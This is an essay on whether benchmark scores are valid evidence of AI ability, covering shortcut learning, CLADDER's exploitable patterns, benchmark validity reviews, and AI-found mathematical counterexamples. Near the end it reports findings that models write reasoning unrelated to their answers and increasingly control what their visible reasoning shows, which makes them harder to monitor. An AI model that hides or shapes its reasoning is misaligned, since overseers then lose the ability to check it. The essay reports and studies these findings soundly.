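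Models' wrong answers are the clearest evidence that they answer exam questions differently from people. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 open models with people on about 1,000 questions in reading, US history and economics. If models and people found the same questions hard, models should give the correct answer a lower probability when fewer people get it right. The correlation was weak, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 on the set of English reading questions where it was strongest, and it was negative on some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds. Larger models were far too confident, and even after the researchers corrected for this, few predicted people's wrong answers better than a rule that treats all wrong answers as equally likely.

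Models share mistakes with one another. On the filtered judges' exam, where Haiku's choices from the options alone were mostly wrong, ten of twelve other models made the same choice as Haiku between 42% and 53% of the time, compared with 25% if their choices were unrelated. Questions that people find easy are not reliably easy for these models, so it is unsafe to assume that a model that solves the hard questions would also solve the easy ones, as a teacher usually can with a pupil.

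## What now counts as evidence of a model's ability

An exam score is weaker evidence about a model than about a pupil, so researchers need other grounds for saying what a model can do. Geirhos and colleagues suggested starting from the rule that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its results. They adapted this rule from Morgan's Canon, the principle in animal psychology that counted against crediting Hans with arithmetic.

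### The case for suspecting a shortcut

People find it hard to imagine doing a difficult task in any way but their own. Geirhos and colleagues think this is why researchers tend to assume that a system that performs like a person also works like one. For example, researchers assumed that rats choosing between coloured walls were looking at the colours, and it seems natural to assume that a network recognises cows by their shape.

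A success is good evidence of an ability only if the model would probably have failed without it. Suppose we think the classifier in the invented cow example is equally likely to follow the grass rule or the outline rule. On an ordinary photograph, the grass rule is right 95% of the time and the outline rule 90%, so a correct answer very slightly favours the grass rule. With swapped backgrounds, the figures are 5% and 90%, so one correct answer makes the outline rule 18 times as likely as the grass rule.

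The rule depends heavily on what counts as "adequate". Grass is an adequate explanation for a score of 95%, because anyone can work out that the grass rule would get that score. The word "not" is a poor explanation for BERT's score on the questions about arguments, because a model that relied on it would have done little better than guessing. An unknown shortcut explains very little, because one could suggest it for any score.

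A shortcut also may not always be the simpler explanation. If a model keeps succeeding as researchers remove one cue after another, a sceptic has to propose a new cue for each success. At some point it is simpler to suppose that the model has the ability. Geirhos and colleagues don't deny that networks can acquire high-level abilities, and their rule only determines who has to produce the evidence.

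### Failures with irrelevant causes

Morgan's Canon guards against crediting a model with too much ability, but researchers can also credit it with too little. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of judging animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of human performance. In some comparisons, for example, human subjects sat on a familiar caregiver's lap, while chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen.

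*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the same worry about tests of grammar, where researchers may demand near-perfect accuracy from a network but dismiss people's errors as slips. The HANS results show how to avoid this double standard. People also made many mistakes on the HANS sentences, so the evidence against BERT was that its mistakes followed the overlap rule.

Buckner also discusses meaningless patterns that networks label as objects with high confidence, such as one labeled a guitar. Zhou and Firestone found that people who had to choose from a list of labels could predict a network's label for such patterns with high accuracy. The network always has to output a label, while a person can normally say that a picture shows nothing in particular, so part of the apparent error may come from the answer format.

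Psychologists describe such cases by distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with babies. They stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to expect unsupported objects to fall. But their hands are clumsy and they drop their toys, which can make it look as if they don't know this.

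Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn it is much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their inability to speak is.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that AI researchers apply this distinction in only one direction. They readily suspect that a model's success hides a lack of competence, but they tend to accept its failures at face value. Millière and Rathkopf give several examples of failures with irrelevant causes:

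- Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked language models which of two sentences was better English, such as one with "every child has" and one with "every child have". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often reflected the grammar better than the models' answers did.
- In one comparison, people beat models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received nothing. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.
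- Some models fail a problem when they have to answer immediately but solve it when they can write out intermediate steps.

Puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" are a harder case. Models matched or beat the average person on these, but did worse when experimenters rearranged the alphabet. The models may have relied on a shortcut that fails when the test distribution changes, or they may have had trouble with counting rather than with analogies. A rearranged alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models did badly without a tool. Giving the model a program that counts would help separate the two explanations.

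This defence can excuse any failure if its supporters choose the conditions after seeing the results, because Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions". It is much more convincing when supporters name the obstacle in advance, remove it, and find that performance recovers. Most users also care about performance rather than competence in this sense. A hospital, for example, needs a system that detects pneumonia under the conditions in which the hospital uses it.

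Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a method because humans don't use it. A network that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but general procedure can add, unlike a giant table of memorised sums, which cannot handle a new one. By the working definition, the general procedure is not a shortcut. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) likewise warn in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that human bias can distort such comparisons. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge co-wrote both that paper and the 2020 shortcut paper.

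### What each kind of test can rule out

Both successes and failures can mislead, so it helps to ask which explanations a test result would rule out. A high score is the reassuring result for most tests in the table, but for the partial-input test it is a low score.

| Evidence | What a reassuring result rules out | What it leaves open | Other causes of a worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-distribution score | Blind guessing, and memory of the training examples | Any shortcut that works throughout the source | Wrong labels, or an awkward answer format |
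| Partial-input test | Cues in the remaining part that the tested model could find | Cues that need both parts, or a better model to find them | Legitimate knowledge or inference |
| Removing or reversing a cue | Heavy reliance on that cue | Every other cue | Damage to the rest of the input |
| Changed-distribution test | Shortcuts that the change breaks | Shortcuts that survive it, such as a chest tube | New examples that are simply harder |
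| Newly written items | Memory of the old items | Cues from writers with the same habits | Harder or less careful questions |
| Generated items | Memory of particular items | Patterns in the generator | Unnatural wording |
| Free answers instead of options | Clues in the options, elimination and most lucky guesses | Memory, and cues in the question | Questions that make no sense alone, or bad marking |

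Reversing a cue is usually more informative than removing it. BERT scored far below chance when word overlap pointed to the wrong answer, a result that deleting words can't produce. However, an experimenter has to identify a cue before reversing it, which isn't necessary when testing models on newly written questions. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Hugh Zhang and others in which models did better on public mathematics questions than on equivalent unpublished ones. The gaps were larger for models more likely to reproduce the public examples, which suggests that memory was partly responsible.

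Geirhos and colleagues say that a good changed-distribution test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution, and be one that most current models struggle with. The third condition makes sense for finding faults, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know how able a model is. One of their recommended tests, ImageNet-A, consists of natural photographs that several leading models consistently got wrong. A low score on it shows that such photographs exist but doesn't show how often a user would meet one.

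Tests built to prevent shortcuts can also contain them. The Winograd Schema Challenge used commonsense questions to avoid the loopholes in the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Geirhos and colleagues report that when language models began to do suspiciously well, researchers examined the challenge and found more opportunities for shortcuts than its designers had expected.

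### A question generator with its own shortcuts

A program that writes new questions on demand seems to stop models from answering from memory, because no model can have seen the questions. Clarke and colleagues studied CLADDER, a 2023 generator of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. CLADDER picks a set of causes, fills in probabilities, works out the correct answer by formula and puts everything into words.

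Here is an invented question of roughly this sort. Half of a town works by day and half by night. Among day workers, insomnia affects 20% of those who don't drink coffee and 30% of those who do. Among night workers, it affects 70% of those who don't and 40% of those who do. If coffee causes these differences, would making everyone drink it increase insomnia?

The answer is no. If everyone drank coffee, the rate would be the average of 30% and 40%, or 35%. If nobody did, it would be the average of 20% and 70%, or 45%. But someone who compared only the first number in each pair would see a rise from 20% without coffee to 30% with it, and say yes.

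In CLADDER's questions about average effects, comparing the first two probabilities almost always gives the right answer, even when the question contains as many as seven. "Collider bias" questions have an even simpler pattern, in which the answer is always no if the question asks whether one thing affects another and always yes if it asks whether one thing does *not* affect another.

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 questions and trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote. Its only inputs were surface features, such as the length of the question, whether it contained words like "increase", and the first, second and last probabilities. The table compares the forest with two OpenAI models, which answered without special training on CLADDER. "Counterfactual" questions are about what would have happened if something had been different.

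| Questions | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | GPT-5.5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.8% | 84.4% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Average effect | 96.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 73.1% | 69.7% | 94.5% |
| Counterfactual | 48.6% | 72.2% | 93.4% | 94.0% |

A classifier with no causal knowledge scores 87% on CLADDER, so a score in the eighties is no evidence of causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the models' results is that the models were trained on CLADDER questions, copies of which are widespread, and learned the patterns of the program that generates them. When they trained four open models on 16,000 of the questions, all four scored above 94%, so the patterns are easy to learn.

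They then removed the background and the description of what causes what from the questions, which lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. As with the SAT passages, the models may still use this information when they have it. A story about smoking and lung disease suggests both what causes what and the likely answer.

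Small changes to a question could also greatly change the models' accuracy. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but removing "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about zero. On an almost identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time to begin with. The accuracy of a model that reasoned reliably about the causes wouldn't vary this much.

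But two rows of the table don't fit the explanation that Clarke and colleagues prefer. The collider questions contain the easiest pattern, so a model that had learned the generator's patterns should get nearly all of them right. GPT-5.6 Sol got about 70%, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning got 51%. The counterfactual questions had no pattern that the random forest could use, yet both models got over 93% of them right with reasoning. The models may have used patterns that the classifier's features don't capture, but it seems at least as likely that they worked out the answers.

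In their last experiment, Clarke and colleagues tested the models on CounterBench, an independent set of similar questions with abstract variable names. All the commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%, and reasoning did not help. The random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1%, and the open models trained on 4,000 CLADDER questions scored 59% to 72%. So CLADDER's patterns are useful on CounterBench, which makes it less likely that the commercial models had learned them. Their failure is evidence against a general ability to reason about causes, but something about the format might have caused it, since the prompt required a one-word answer.

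The study shows that CLADDER scores alone are poor evidence of causal reasoning, though the models may still have the ability. Its most useful recommendation is to train a simple classifier on the public data and report the classifier's score alongside the models'. On CLADDER, the score to beat would then be 87% instead of 50%. Clarke and colleagues also suggest keeping the generator secret, or building one so faithful to reality that all its patterns hold outside the test, though they think the latter is unlikely to succeed.

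### Whether benchmarks live up to their names

A benchmark named for an ability, such as "causal reasoning", needs evidence that it measures that ability. Educational testers have for decades demanded such evidence, which they call evidence of validity, and AI researchers have recently begun to do the same.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how makers of language model benchmarks support their claims. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences down to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper.

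About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. About 38% reused human exams or other existing material, which can subtly limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that uses easy numbers because it bans calculators. A model's score on it may not predict how the model handles awkward numbers.

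The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers of the same paper often disagreed. On the 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers only what papers reported, so a benchmark can be sound even if its makers never defended it.

Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. This omission matters more as scores rise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, of which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning the best models' scores had bunched together. On a 500-question benchmark, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, so a one-point lead could easily be luck.

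Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity directly with a method that psychologists introduced in 1959. Tests that measure the same thing should rank people more similarly than tests that measure different things. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, and compared the rankings. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of problems with answer format.

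Reasoning benchmarks and knowledge benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as with benchmarks of their own kind. Desai and colleagues also found that a single ability score for each model predicted its answers to individual questions on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark almost as well as two separate scores did.

Reasoning and knowledge could still be different abilities. Among children aged 5 to 15, the taller ones tend to know more words because they tend to be older, but height isn't a measure of vocabulary. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the largest are probably better at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for such general differences. Their result does show that a high rank on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular.

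By contrast, the safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as "bias", often ranked models quite differently. Either some of them are poor measures, or the label covers several different things.

The format of the answers also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues studied benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by another model, predicted how closely two benchmarks' rankings agreed about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. The two effects are hard to separate if most benchmarks on a subject use the same format. One multiple-choice benchmark on refusing harmful requests helps to separate them, because its rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of free-answer benchmarks on refusal.

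Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, may reflect reasoning ability more than bias. It is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore improve its model's "bias" score by making the model better at noticing missing information, without changing how it treats men and women.

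Checks like these require every model's answer to every question, which researchers often don't publish. In the cow example, only the individual results show the pattern in the grass rule's errors. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing such results should be the default. The paper introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

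Publishing the questions makes them more likely to end up in training data, so this proposal conflicts with the advice to keep generators secret. The paper argues that the risk is manageable. A reasonable compromise might be to publish the questions once the benchmark is no longer in use, though the findings would then come too late for anyone who relied on its scores.

SWE-bench Verified, once the best-known test of coding ability, had faults that an overall score could not reveal. Models have to fix reported problems in the code of real software projects, and automatic tests check whether each fix works. This format avoids multiple-choice clues and artificial questions. But the research organisation Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests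 that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

The benchmark might overstate a model's ability if the model saw the problems in training, or understate it if the tests are faulty. These two faults can also combine. If a test accepts only a fix that closely resembles the original, a model that remembers the original will pass, while a model that writes an equally good but different fix will fail.

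### What a model's stated reasoning proves

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, much as students show their working. This reasoning sometimes reveals a shortcut, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro's reason for choosing the car engine. Sound reasoning is weaker evidence of ability, because the model may have reached the answer some other way.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how this can happen. They trained small language models on two-step sums in which numbers wrap around after 96, so that −1 becomes 96. A typical example was:

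2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The middle part is the written reasoning. To test whether a model used it, the experimenters replaced the 18 with a random number. If the number is 50, a model that follows its own reasoning should answer 31 (50 − 19), while one that answers from the original question should still give 96. Pfungst's mistimed head movements worked in much the same way.

The researchers put errors into some of the training examples, either in the question or in the written step, and left the final answers unchanged. When errors in the written step were rare, the models learned to follow it. Above a certain error rate, they increasingly ignored the step and calculated the answer from the question. At a moderate error rate, a model first learned to follow the step and later to ignore it.

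Training therefore favoured whichever part of the example predicted the answer better, as it does with grass and outlines. When the examples contained no errors, both methods would have been perfectly accurate, but the models still followed the written step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, because using the written step leaves one operation to do, while working from the question requires two. Here the preference for simple rules helped the models learn what people would want them to learn.

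These were tiny models that wrote a single step, so the error rates at which they changed methods are weak evidence about commercial systems. But the experiment shows that a model can write out correct working that plays no part in its answer. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier findings that large models sometimes write reasoning to justify an answer they already have, and that the order of the options can influence that answer.

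People also give unreliable explanations of their own choices. Buckner describes experiments on "choice blindness", in which people choose between options and the experimenter secretly hands them one they rejected. Most people readily explain why they chose it. This is a good reason not to demand more of models' explanations than of people's, but it doesn't make either more reliable.

A lack of written reasoning is not evidence of a shortcut either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. A correct answer with no working, which might once have suggested memory or a lucky cue, may now come from a calculation the model never wrote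 down.

So written reasoning is most informative when researchers experiment on it. If changing a step changes the answer in the way the step implies, the model was using that step. If nothing changes, the model may have relied on a shortcut, or it may have solved the problem properly in steps it didn't write down. The institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning for overseeing models, so researchers will probably keep reading it despite these doubts.

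### Problems without an answer key

Every test so far has an answer that its makers knew. In 2026, AI models also solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points on a plane. Points in a square grid have nearly two such pairs per point. Erdős found arrangements that do somewhat better and conjectured that none could do much better than those. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

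The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false for lists of three or more numbers.

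Anyone can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculating the map's Jacobian determinant and finding two different inputs that give the same output, which shows that the map has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

Dataset artefacts cannot explain these results, because there were no answer options with telltale wording and no answer key for a model to have memorised. The models had no doubt learned a great deal from published mathematics, as mathematicians do. A proof is valid however the model found it, so it doesn't matter whether the method was unfamiliar or whether the model's stated reasoning describes how it got there. Tao's remark also rules out the explanation that a computer simply tried possibilities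 until one worked. By the standard of Morgan's Canon, it is hard to think of an adequate explanation that doesn't credit the system with considerable mathematical ability.

A few famous results can be strong evidence of that ability, but they don't show how often a model succeeds, because people seldom hear about the problems that AI fails to solve. Each correct answer on a benchmark may prove little, but the benchmark's makers can count the failures. Mathematicians could get both strong evidence and a success rate by drawing up a list of open problems in advance and publishing the outcome of every attempt.

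Credit can also be hard to assign when people work with a model. They may choose the problem, suggest an approach or discard bad attempts, and "found with" an AI model could mean that the model did a little of the work or nearly all of it. Such a result is evidence of what the people and the model can do together, and the same model might do much less for someone who knows no mathematics.

Success on a famous problem also doesn't guarantee success on an easy one in another subject. In February 2026, three months before the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, few models could reliably answer the question about the car wash. The OpenAI model that produced the disproof was not public, so it can't have been among those tested. It might well have answered correctly that you should take the car, but the disproof isn't evidence of whether it would have.
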